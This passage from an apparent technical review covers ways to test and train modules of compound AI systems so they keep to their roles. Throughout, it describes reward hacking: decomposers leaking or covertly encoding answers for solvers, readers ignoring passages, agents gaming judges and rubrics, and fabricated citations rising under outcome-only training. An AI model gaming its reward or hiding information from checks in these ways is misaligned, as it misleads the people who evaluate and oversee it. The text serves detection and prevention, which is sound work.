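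Suppose two pipelines both answer 55% of questions correctly. (All the figures in this example are invented.) With the copying model as the solver, the honest pipeline falls to 10% and the leaking one only to 52%. The honest pipeline keeps a few correct answers because some questions contain their own answer, such as those that ask which of two people was born first. To measure this floor, the tester gives the copying model the original questions without any decomposition. If it scores 8%, the share of the system's advantage that survives the substitution is

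(score with the copying model − floor) / (normal score − floor).

This gives 2/47 (4%) for the honest pipeline and 44/47 (94%) for the leaking one. The floor also accounts for a small model that answers from memory despite instructions not to.

The basic version misses leaks of intermediate answers. In the Imperial example, the sub-questions name Pecos County but the final answer is Crockett County, so a copying model would return the wrong county and the decomposer would pass the test. To catch this leak, the tester keeps the real solver but overwrites its first answer with a wrong one, such as Travis County. If the decomposer hasn't leaked the first answer, its last sub-question refers to #1, so the solver would look for Travis County's neighbours and the final answer should change. If the sub-question already names Pecos County, the final answer stays the same.

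A copying model also misses answers that the decomposer encodes in its choice of phrasing. The tester can look for these with an independent solver of similar ability that has never trained with this decomposer and so cannot have learned the code.

| Solver (invented figures) | Honest decomposer | Decomposer that states the answer | Decomposer that uses a code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 55% | 55% |
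| Copying model | 10% | 52% | 10% |
| Independent solver | 54% | 54% | 25% |

A drop in performance with the independent solver is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that there is a code. The original solver may have adapted to the decomposer's legitimate style.

The same test works for other pairs of modules. To test a planner, the tester replaces the reasoning agent with a substitute that repeats the last number in the planner's message. To test a tutor, the tester replaces the student with one that can only copy. The replaced module always comes after the module being tested. Replacing the module before it, such as the retriever that supplies a reader, is just another way to change the tested module's input.

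A tester can also replace a module with a perfect one. In *Verification Without Sufficiency*, Kumar (2026) compared several ways of selecting passages for a reader model, including an ideal selector that supplied exactly the right ones. On two-step questions from MuSiQue, the ideal selector beat the best practical one by 23.6 percentage points when the reader had 3 billion parameters, but by only 5.0 points when it had 0.5 billion. On HotpotQA, the small reader did slightly worse with the ideal selector. If perfect passages bring no improvement, the reader may be ignoring them or may be too weak to use them. Repeating the test with a stronger reader would help show which.

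### Why credit for the score is a different measure

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) also replace modules in *Who's the MVP?*, but to measure how much each one contributes to success. Their agents have modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, all run by Llama 3 8B by default. They swap the model under test into each of the 16 possible combinations of modules, then calculate each module's Shapley value, which is its average effect on the success rate over all possible orders of swapping.

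A high Shapley value can come from a role violation. In the invented example, suppose the solver alone answers 20% of the original questions. With two modules, the decomposer's value is

½ × (decomposer alone − neither) + ½ × (both − solver alone),

where "decomposer alone" means that the copying model stands in for the solver. The honest decomposer gets ½ × (10 − 8) + ½ × (55 − 20) = 18.5 points, and its solver gets 28.5. The leaking decomposer gets 39.5 points and its solver 7.5. A developer who used these values to decide where to invest would favour the leaking decomposer, although the individual scores behind them would reveal the problem. Yang and colleagues' default model would also be a poor substitute in a role test, because it can do part of the work itself.

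### Looking inside the model

A tester with access to the weights can block the model's attention to one message and see whether the model's next output changes. Zhang and colleagues used this test to find lazy agents. Some measures need only token probabilities, which some APIs provide. One example is the perplexity ratio that Zhou and colleagues used to detect leaks.

Changes to the weights during training may also give a warning. Cao and colleagues compared the direction of each epoch's weight update with the previous one using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the decomposer trained only on outcomes, the similarity rose from 0.23 to 0.55 around epochs 4 and 5, just as leakage surged. For the reader, it fluctuated around 0.32 while the use of passages steadily declined. A developer watching for a peak in similarity would have caught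 the decomposer's leakage but probably missed the reader's declining use of passages.

### Where the tests go wrong

Text matching misses any leak that doesn't contain the expected words. "The county whose seat is Fort Stockton" identifies Pecos County without naming it. A list of aliases helps catch alternative names, but not codes or descriptions like this one.

Swapped passages can also fail in the opposite way, by making a good reader look bad when the new fact is implausible, such as a mountain being in another state. To avoid this, the tester can swap facts that do change, or use invented companies and people that the model has no memory of. Invented subjects only test whether the reader can use a passage, not whether it would prefer the passage to its memory.

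Model judges catch more paraphrases than a text search, but they make errors of their own. To correct for these, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a sample of items that both people and the judge have labelled. Applied to role violations, the sample gives the judge's sensitivity, q₁, which is the share of real violations it flags, and its specificity, q₀, the share of acceptable messages it passes. The corrected rate is

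(share flagged + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

If a judge flags 20% of messages, with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected rate is 0.15/0.55, or 27%. The correction is unreliable when the judge is very poor. With a sensitivity of 0.1, like the panel of models in Kadir's comparison, and a specificity of 0.99, the denominator is 0.09, so a change of one point in the share flagged moves the corrected rate by 11 points.

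*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that a judge's error rates may differ between two models, so developers should not assume that one labelled sample is enough for both. The same caution applies to one module before and after training. If training makes a decomposer's leaks more subtly worded, the judge may miss more of them and report a false improvement.

Automatic checks of whether a passage supports an answer work poorly on multi-hop questions. Kumar used AUC to measure how well an entailment model ranked real evidence above distracting passages. AUC is the probability that the model scores a piece of real evidence higher than a distracting passage, so 0.5 is chance. The model's AUC was 0.927 on questions that a single passage can answer, but only 0.643 on HotpotQA and 0.560 on MuSiQue, because no single passage in those datasets supports the whole answer.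 A tester who checks passages one at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that a faithful reader invented its answers.

Kumar found that checking each passage against the relevant sub-question raised the AUC for the later steps in MuSiQue from 0.546 to 0.840 when the sub-questions came from the data set itself. With sub-questions written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which also saw the top retrieved passage, the AUC reached only 0.637.

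These tests also need a written description of the module's role that settles borderline cases. Suppose a passage says that Mount Diablo is near Walnut Creek, and the reader uses its memory to place Walnut Creek in California. One designer may see this as ordinary reading and another as a violation. The rules for sub-questions also conflict on whether a decomposer may name an intermediate answer. If testers decide such cases after seeing the results, they can greatly raise or lower the violation rate.

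### How many items a test needs

For a rate p measured on n independent items, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Cao and colleagues' test of the reader used 176 items, so a measured rate near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way.

| Items | Margin for a rate near 50% | Margin for a rate near 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 13 points | 8 points |
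| 100 | 10 points | 6 points |
| 176 | 7 points | 4 points |
| 400 | 5 points | 3 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 2 points |

The margin for the difference between two separate samples is about 1.4 times as large, or roughly 10 points with 176 items in each. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components. On 100 mathematics problems, the highest score was 43%, with an interval from 33% to 53%. The next two scores were 42% and 38%, so 100 problems are too few to show which of the three combinations is best.

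Testing both versions of a system on the same questions makes the measured difference between them much more precise. On 500 HotpotQA questions, Kumar's reader answered 55% correctly with the ideal passages and 47% with all five retrieved passages. It answered 68 questions correctly only with the ideal passages and 28 only with the retrieved ones. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a margin of error of about 6 points for the 8-point difference, while comparing them question by question gives about 4.

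The substitution test needs fewer items because the effect is large. With 50 questions per pipeline, the margin of error for the difference between 10% and 52% is about 16 points, far less than the 42-point gap. Detecting rare violations takes many more items. If a tester finds no violations in n items, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 5% for 60 items.

The formula assumes the items are independent, so three sub-questions from one chain should not count as three independent items. It also leaves out variation between training runs, which a tester can measure only by training the system more than once.

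### What current metrics would catch

*Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of ways to validate agents, found that most still measure task success or score the process broadly, partly because outcome scores are easier to scale than audits of each run. RAG systems have more specific metrics. The software package *ragR* (2026) implements four from a widely used set called RAGAS. Two rate the retrieved passages for precision and for whether they contain enough to support the reference answer. The other two rate whether the passages support the system's answer (faithfulness) and whether that answer addresses the question. *RAGXplain* (2025) uses six metrics for the links between the question, passages, answer and reference answer.

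*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) splits each answer into separate claims. Its "self-knowledge" metric is the share of claims that are correct but have no support in the passages. Across eight systems, this share was only 0.8% to 3.4%. The metric can understate memory use because it doesn't count remembered claims that also appear in the passages. For GPT-4, it fell from 3.4% to 1.4% when a better retriever replaced BM25. The better passages covered more of the correct claims, so the metric could have fallen even if GPT-4 relied on its memory just as much.

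*RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) combines two of these measurements by checking whether the retrieved passages contain the answer and whether a model judge rates the response as faithful to those passages. On 59 questions about medical guidelines, the best system answered 42 correctly, but the passages contained the answer to only 34. The system therefore answered at least 8 questions correctly when the passages did not contain the answer, even though the judge's average faithfulness score was 0.84 out of 1.

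The paper also reports that 20 responses (33.9%) were "lucky guesses", but this figure is less secure. The paper counts a response as a lucky guess if the passages lack the answer and the judge still calls the response faithful, whether or not it is correct. Another 29 responses count as "effective use". The two groups total 49 responses, but the system answered only 42 questions correctly, so at least 7 of the 49 were wrong. The program that searched the passages for answers may also have missed some that were worded differently. With so few questions, the margin of error on the 33.9% is about 12 points.

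Behaviour-driven testing, borrowed from software engineering, starts from a description of what the system should do. *Evaluating Compound AI Systems through Behaviors, Not Benchmarks* (Bhagat, Shastry and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write specifications with a context ("given"), a user's need ("when") and the expected behaviour ("then"). For example, when a user asks about a flight between time zones, the system should convert the times. The method generates 300 specifications, selects 30 that are varied and cover many documents, and turns those with enough source material into conversations.

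The tests were harder than existing ones. An assistant that answers questions about celebrities failed 63.2% of the time in a scenario about political influence, compared with 24.6% on a standard human-written set. When people scored answers based on the same documents, the gap was smaller, at 32.2% against 22.3%. But the tests count only wrong final answers as failures, so a correct answer reached by a shortcut would pass. In most of the tests, a model judge scored the answers, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.70 with human ratings.

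None of these papers applied its metrics to the leaking decomposer or the reader that used memory, so the table shows what the metrics' definitions imply for those two cases.

| Metric | Leaking decomposer | Reader that answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the passages | Misses it | Catches it only if the passages don't support the answer |
| Correct claims absent from the passages | Misses it | Catches it only if retrieval failed |
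| Retrieval success combined with faithfulness | Misses it | Catches some cases in which retrieval failed |
| Rules extracted from the prompt | Probably catches it, if the prompt forbids leaking | Catches it only if the answer visibly conflicts with the passages |
| Each module's credit for the score | Shows it as a valuable decomposer | May show it as a retriever of little value |
| Wrong final answers in behaviour tests | Misses it | Catches it only if memory is wrong |

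Several of these metrics are much more useful when the tester changes the input. A faithfulness score cannot show whether the reader used the passage or its memory if both give the same answer, but it can once the tester swaps the evidence so that the answers differ. Behaviour-driven specifications could also describe a module's role. For example, given a passage that places Mount Diablo in Nevada, when the user asks whether the two mountains share a state, then the reader answers no.

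Rule-based benchmarks for agents come closer to testing whether a module performs its role. In *BABA-Bench*, 254 runs reached the right outcome by an invalid route, and 126 of them contained an action or message without the required evidence. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases, 81.6%, but broke a rule in 36% of those. Developers of a compound system would still have to write equivalent rules for each of its modules.

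### An audit in order

A team could combine the tests as follows, starting with the cheapest.

1. Write down each module's role, including what it must leave to others. Have two people label about 50 real messages independently, and use their disagreements to settle the borderline cases before testing begins.
2. Log every message between modules, along with the prompt and model version. Take the log from the software that runs the system.
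3. Measure the floors. Run the reader without passages, and the solver on the original questions. If the system was trained, run the untrained version too.
4. Search the messages for correct answers and their aliases, excluding any that appeared in the user's question. Count final and intermediate answers separately, and look for blanks and copies.
5. Change the inputs. Swap evidence for readers, using facts that could plausibly have changed, and plant errors for reviewers. Keep some normal items in the test, because a module that rejects everything would also pass a test made up only of planted errors.
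6. Replace the module after the suspect with a copying model. Then overwrite one intermediate answer at a time, and try an independent solver if the modules trained together.
7. Use a model judge for violations that the earlier steps cannot detect, and correct its rate with a sample that people have labelled. Label a new sample whenever the module changes.
8. If the weights are available, measure how much each message affects the next, especially where the other tests disagree.
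9. Repeat the tests on the same questions at intervals during training and after every change of model. Report the violation rate beside the end-to-end score. Averaging the two would let a high score hide violations, which is why *Beyond Task Completion* rejects any run that breaks a mandatory rule.

A team that reaches its models only through an API can do everything except step 8, if it writes the prompts and passes the messages between modules itself. It should send some items several times, because the model's answers may vary, and repeat the audit regularly in case the provider updates the model without notice. If a vendor runs the whole system and shows only the final answer, the team cannot read messages or replace modules. It can still edit a document in the corpus, wait for the system to index the new version, and ask a question whose answer should have changed. If the old answer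 comes back, either the retriever missed the edited document or the reader ignored it, and the team would need the vendor's logs to find out which.

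## Training methods that keep modules to their roles

If tests show that a module is departing from its role during training, the developer can change the reward so that the violation no longer increases it, or limit how much training can change the module. Role Anchor, the penalty that Cao and colleagues used on their decomposer and reader, takes the second approach. It compares the module's predictions under two prompts and penalises any change in the difference between them during training.

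### How Role Anchor works

The role prompt describes the module's job, and the neutral prompt leaves out the part the designer wants to protect. The reader's neutral prompt asks only for a concise answer. The decomposer's neutral prompt still asks for sub-questions with references such as "#1", but omits the ban on writing answers from the passages.

A language model writes one token at a time, and gives each possible next token v a probability that depends on the preceding text h. The role utility of a token is

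u(h, v) = log p(v given h and the role prompt) − log p(v given h and the neutral prompt).

A token's utility u is positive if the role prompt makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. Cao and colleagues call u a utility because the module's predictions under the role prompt are the ones that maximise the average of u minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the neutral predictions. In that sense, the module acts as if it were pursuing u while staying close to its default behaviour.

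At each position in the text, the method takes the five tokens that the current model considers most likely and subtracts their average utility from each one's utility. This step is called centring. A frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning supplies the centred utilities of the same five tokens for comparison. With ū for the current values and ū₀ for the original ones, the penalty is

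L = average of (ū − ū₀)² over the five tokens and all positions.

Training then maximises

average reward − λL,

with one such penalty for each module that has a role. The number λ sets the strength of the constraint, and λ = 0 is ordinary outcome-only training.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose the decomposer is working on the Everest question and has written "What is the population of". To keep the arithmetic short, assume that only three tokens can come next: "#" (which starts a reference), "Nepal" (which leaks an answer), and "the". The probabilities are invented.

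| State of the model | Neutral prompt: #, Nepal, the | Role prompt: #, Nepal, the | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 | 0 |
| Leaks less under both prompts | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.81, 0.04, 0.15 | 0 |
| Ignores the role prompt | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Leaks more under both prompts | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.24, 0.62, 0.14 | 0 |

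Before training, the utilities are ln(0.70/0.40) = 0.56 for "#", ln(0.10/0.40) = −1.39 for "Nepal" and 0 for "the". Their average is −0.28, so the centred values are 0.84, −1.11 and 0.28.

In the second row, the model has become better at its job even without the role prompt. The role prompt still favours "#" over "Nepal" by the same factor as before. But probabilities must add up to 1, so all three utilities fall by 0.26, to 0.30, −1.65 and −0.26. Centring removes this uniform shift, so the penalty is zero. Without centring, the penalty would be 0.26², or 0.07, and the method would discourage a real improvement.

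In the third row, the role prompt no longer has any effect. All the utilities are zero, and the penalty is (0.84² + 1.11² + 0.28²)/3 = 0.67.

Cao and colleagues prove that the penalty is zero exactly when the current and original utilities differ by the same amount for every token at a given position. The role prompt then changes the relative odds of any two tokens just as it did before training. A zero penalty does not guarantee that the module still does its job. In the last row, the chance of a leak under the role prompt has risen from 10% to 62%, yet the penalty is zero because leaking has also become more common under the neutral prompt. The penalty allows this change for the same reason that it allows the improvement in the second row.

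Many training methods already penalize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current model and the original one. This penalty would be larger for the last row than for the second, since the divergence under the role prompt is 0.82 in the last row and 0.04 in the second. A developer could combine the penalty with Role Anchor, although Cao and colleagues compared Role Anchor only with unconstrained training. Their decomposer's insertion rate stayed at 0.14, so it did not exploit this loophole much. Measuring the trained decomposer's insertion rate under the neutral prompt would show whether leaking had become more common by default.

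The proof also covers every token in the vocabulary, while the penalty covers only five at each position. A leaked name will usually be among those five when the model is likely to write it, so this gap is probably small. A bigger concern is that the penalty weights the five tokens equally. When the model is almost certain of the next token, the other four rarely appear in the text, but changes in their probabilities can still make up most of the penalty.

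### Whether the original model knew its role

Role Anchor assumes that the role prompt's effect on the original model is a good stand-in for what the designer wants. To check this, Cao and colleagues ran the untrained models with the role prompt and with a neutral prompt. The role prompt did better on all three measures. Compared with the neutral prompt, it raised the reader's evidence-following accuracy, lowered the reader's accuracy with random passages from 0.272 to 0.205, and lowered the decomposer's insertion rate from 0.21 to 0.13. They recommend rewriting the role prompt if it fails this check.

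The margins are small, at 14 and 12 questions out of 176 for the reader. The decomposer's role prompt prevented only about 38% of the leaks that occurred under the neutral prompt, and Role Anchor preserved that partial success. The method can keep a module following its role prompt about as closely as it did before, but it has no term that pushes leaks towards zero. It can even hinder a reduction in leaks, because the squared difference also grows if training makes the module follow the role prompt more strictly. Cao and colleagues argue that training should rarely make the prompt's effect much stronger, but the designer needs a stronger effect when the decomposer starts out breaking its main rule in one sub-question out of eight. It would be better to improve the prompt, or fine-tune the decomposer on examples without leaks, before fixing the reference.

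The choice of neutral prompt matters for the same reason. Both decomposer prompts ask for references such as "#1", so the difference between them doesn't fully represent that part of the decomposer's role. The neutral prompt also forbids commentary, which the role prompt does not mention, so Role Anchor may preserve an incidental difference in style.

The check on the reader used the untrained model, but the reference was the model after its initial fine-tuning, which had raised evidence-following accuracy to about 0.86. If fine-tuning taught the reader to follow its passages under any prompt, the difference between the prompts may have shrunk, and Role Anchor would then protect less of that behaviour. The reader did keep following its passages, so the reference was good enough in this case. Repeating the check after fine-tuning would take only a few more runs of the model.

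### How strong the penalty should be

Cao and colleagues tried several values of λ on each system. For the reader, the smallest value, 0.02, produced the gains in accuracy and evidence-following already described. Larger values lowered accuracy and improved evidence-following only slightly more. The main experiment used 0.05.

It is unclear whether Role Anchor raises or lowers the reader's accuracy. With the penalty, the reader answered 12 more questions correctly in this comparison but 12 fewer in the main results. Without it, the reader's accuracy was 0.34 in this comparison and 0.447 in the main results. That difference is about 19 questions, which is larger than either change. Evidence-following improved clearly in both comparisons.

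The decomposer needed a much stronger penalty than the reader. The main experiment used a λ of 1.00 for the decomposer, 20 times the reader's setting. As λ rose to that value, the insertion rate fell almost steadily, while accuracy fell at values from 0.10 to 0.50 and partly recovered at 1.00. Because the settings differ so much, a developer has to search for λ again for each system. A sensible choice is the smallest value at which the module passes a direct test of its role, such as an evidence swap.

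The method adds a moderate amount of training time, which the search multiplies. The frozen copy has to process every text under both prompts, which added about 22% to training time for the RAG system and 18% for the decomposer system. On a single A100 graphics processor, a run took roughly two and a half hours for the RAG system and under five hours for the decomposer system.

### Whether it blocks the shortcut or just slows learning

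A penalty could reduce leaks just by keeping the module from learning much. To check this, Cao and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between successive weight updates. With Role Anchor, the average similarity fell from 0.36 to 0.07 for the decomposer, but only from 0.32 to 0.20 for the reader. They believe the reader could still get better at extracting answers from its passages, while the decomposer had little left to learn once it could no longer leak.

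The paper then defines a "drift direction" as the average update of the unconstrained module during the epochs when its behaviour changed fastest (4 to 6 for the decomposer and 2 to 6 for the reader). The unconstrained updates had an average projection onto this direction of 0.50 for the decomposer and 0.22 for the reader. With Role Anchor, the projections were −0.06 and 0.006. The paper concludes that the method steers learning away from the shortcut and does not merely suppress it.

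This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the drift direction was defined using the unconstrained updates, which would align with it in any case. Three unrelated updates of equal size would each have a cosine similarity of 0.58 with their average, and five would each have a similarity of 0.45. The near-zero values with Role Anchor are also hard to interpret, since two training runs can move millions of weights in unrelated directions and still learn similar behaviour. A useful control would be a second unconstrained run from the same starting weights, with the questions in a different order. If that run also leaked but its update projected close to zero on the drift direction, the projection would be a poor indicator of leaking. The insertion rate is better evidence that Role Anchor works, because it measures the behaviour itself.

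All of these results come from two systems, with models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Role Anchor requires trainable weights, token probabilities under both prompts and a frozen copy of the model, so it cannot constrain a search engine that matches terms or a model that the developer can reach only through an API. It also does not suit systems in which the developer optimises the prompt, because the prompt is then no longer a fixed statement of the role.

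### A separate reward for each module

A developer can instead give each module its own reward. *Optimas*, which appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, learns these rewards from the final score. To compare two outputs of one module, it runs the rest of the system several times with each and labels the one with the higher average final score as preferred. It then trains a reward model r on many such pairs by minimising

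−log σ(r(preferred output) − r(other output)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each module can then improve against its own reward without a full run of the system at every step. *Optimas* keeps a change only if it also raises the final score on a small set of held-out questions.

Across five systems, this method's average relative gain over the best alternative was 11.92%, with a range of 1.8% to 22.1%. On validation data, the learned rewards scored the better of two outputs higher 78% of the time. GPT-4o, given 20 examples, picked the better output about half the time.

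*Optimas* does not prevent leaks that raise the chance of a correct final answer. In the earlier invented example, a question has a 25% chance of a correct final answer with honest sub-questions and a 40% chance if the decomposer leaks the intermediate answer. *Optimas* would label the leaking version as preferred and train the decomposer to produce more like it. The paper proves that, under idealised conditions, maximising a module's local reward and maximising the final score lead to the same solution, so the method is working as intended when it rewards such a leak.

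One of the paper's examples shows how a local reward can inherit a bias from the final metric. The metric for HotpotQA was F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words and penalises superfluous ones. The learned reward came to favour short outputs, and the optimised prompt explicitly limited their length. The designer hadn't asked for short answers, although they are harmless here.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* bases each agent's credit on its marginal influence on the final result. This should help with an agent that returns blanks, because a blank contributes nothing, but not with a leaking decomposer, which has a large influence on the result.

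A reward based on a written description of each role comes closer to what the designer wants. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes one such system, MALT, which trains a generator, a verifier and a refiner, and scores each role's steps against its own rubric. The survey reports a 14.14% improvement over a single agent. A decomposer's rubric could forbid leaks outright. But designers have to write a rubric by hand for every task, and a module can still earn full marks despite a violation that the rubric doesn't cover. The tutors that disclosed solutions in ways their judge allowed are an example.

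### Credit for finding evidence

For search agents, part of the role is easy to score, because a program can check whether the agent retrieved the right passages. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, built 14,000 training questions from linked facts in Wikipedia and recorded the sub-questions and supporting passages for each. Their main signal is coverage:

coverage = sub-questions whose passages the agent has retrieved / all sub-questions.

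A search earns credit only if it raises coverage above its previous maximum, so repeating a successful search earns nothing. The team tried two ways of using this credit with a 4-billion-parameter model. One adds a quarter of the final coverage to the reward for the whole attempt. The other credits only the words of the query that found the evidence, based on how that search compared with searches at the same step in other attempts.

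| Training | Average F1 on seven test sets |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 51.25 |
| Coverage added to the reward for the whole attempt | 52.64 |
| Coverage credited to the query that earned it | 54.34 |
| The same credits, shuffled between attempts | 52.22 |

Shuffling the credit among queries removed about two-thirds of the gain, although the total credit was the same, so it matters which query receives the credit.

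The method improved the agent's searching, but the results don't show that it improved the agent's use of what it found. On 1,200 separate questions, average coverage rose from 27.5% to 32.0%. Among questions with the same coverage, the new agent's answers were not consistently better than the old one's. An agent that retrieves every passage and then answers from memory still earns full retrieval credit, so the reader can still take this shortcut.

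The agent can also earn credit without reasoning in the intended order. One question asks for the dynasty of a Burmese monarch's father. The agent's first search identified the monarch and returned a passage about the father's dynasty, but it didn't identify the father. Coverage was still two-thirds, despite the missing middle step. A stricter version withholds credit for a fact until the agent has found the evidence for the earlier steps, which would give one-third here. When credit was assigned to individual queries, the stricter version scored 52.96, worse than the simple one.

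A query writer can also do well under this reward by putting the answer in its query. In one printed example, the agent had to name the institution where a historian was a professor. Its second query contained both his name and "California Institute of Technology", which raised coverage from one half to complete. The agent had read both names in its first set of results, so this was a reasonable way to confirm them. But an agent that remembered the names could have written the same query at the start and earned credit for it. If the designer wants the agent to search without relying on what it remembers, retrieval credit may encourage the opposite.

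### Making credit depend on the evidence

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, add a condition on how the agent uses its evidence. Their agent answers medical questions after searching guidelines, a database of medical facts and research abstracts. It writes a summary of the evidence, with a citation for each claim, and then an answer. A correct answer earns credit only if a separate model finds that every claim follows from a source it cites:

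reward = (1 if the answer is correct) × (1 if every claim has support) + smaller terms.

The smaller terms reward well-supported claims and relevant searches, and penalise long series of searches. The table compares three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. A claim counts as fabricated if it has no citation or the cited text does not support it.

| Training | Accuracy | Fabricated claims |
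|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Then reinforcement learning on the final answer | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Then reinforcement learning with the condition | 75.1% | 4.7% |

Outcome-only training nearly doubled the rate of fabricated claims while accuracy rose by five points. The condition reversed the increase in fabrication without lowering accuracy. This test used a different judge from the one in training, GPT-5.5, so the low rate does not just reflect an agent that had learned to satisfy the training judge.

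*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied text, reports a milder version of the same pattern. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on task scores alone raised its main score from 50.7 to 53.5 but lowered the faithfulness of its reasoning steps from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both.

Chen and colleagues anticipated some ways to game the condition. They penalise extra searches because an agent could cite many sources for each claim to raise the chance that one of them supports it. An agent that never searches fails the condition automatically, because it has nothing to cite.

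Another gap is that the condition tests whether the sources support the claims, but not whether the answer follows from the claims. An agent could answer from memory and fill its summary with true statements that have little to do with the answer. The agent seems not to have done this much, since the overlap between its claims and those that physicians considered necessary rose from 58.7 to 82.6 out of 100. More subtly, the agent might start from a remembered answer and then look for sources that support it. A clinician could still check those sources. But if the evidence changed, the agent might keep its old answer and find something else to cite, and only an evidence-swap test would reveal that.

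### Hiding names from the reward

The last method limits what the reward can depend on. *Cycle-Consistent Search* (An, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains a search agent without using the correct answers. A second model, whose weights stay fixed, tries to reconstruct the user's question from the record of the agent's searches and results. The reward is the similarity between the embeddings of the real and reconstructed questions. The method assumes that a good series of searches contains enough information to work out what the user wanted to know.

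An agent could exploit this by copying the question into its first query. The team therefore removes the final answer from the record, because answers often restate the question. It also replaces the names in the queries with tags for their type, such as a person or a place, though the search engine still receives the full query. To test the effect, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with four versions of the record.

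| What the second model receives | Average accuracy on seven test sets |
|---|---|
| Queries, results and final answer | 56.1% |
| Queries and results | 54.5% |
| Results only | 58.4% |
| Queries with names hidden, and results | 60.6% |

Hiding the names raised accuracy by 6.1 points. It also worked better than removing the queries, probably because the remaining words help explain why the agent looked for each result. The case for removing the final answer is weaker. With unmasked queries, removing the answer lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, and the comparison did not include a version that kept the answer but hid the names.

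The agent scored about as well as Search-R1, which learns from correct answers and reached 60.1% with the same model. With two other models, the new method was 1.3 points behind Search-R1 with one and 1.3 points ahead with the other.

An agent can copy more than names from the question into its query. In one printed example, the query repeats a question about which pianist born in 1954 composed *Wenji*, and the program hides only the title. The results were about someone else, and the search earned a low reward. The second model is told to give no reconstruction when the results don't support the question, so the method relies on that model's judgement as well as on the masking. The reward also doesn't depend on the final answer, so an agent that searches well and then answers from memory loses no reward. Retrieval credit has the same gap.

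Masking could also work against the decomposer's leaks. MuSiQue supplies the correct intermediate answers, so during training a program could replace each leaked answer with the proper reference before the solver reads the sub-question. Writing "Pecos County" would then bring no more reward than writing "#1". The program would have to change the solver's input, not just the input to a separate scoring model, because the solver's answer determines the reward. A decomposer could still leak the answer by describing it, as in "the county whose seat is Fort Stockton", and training might make such descriptions more common once names no longer earned extra reward.
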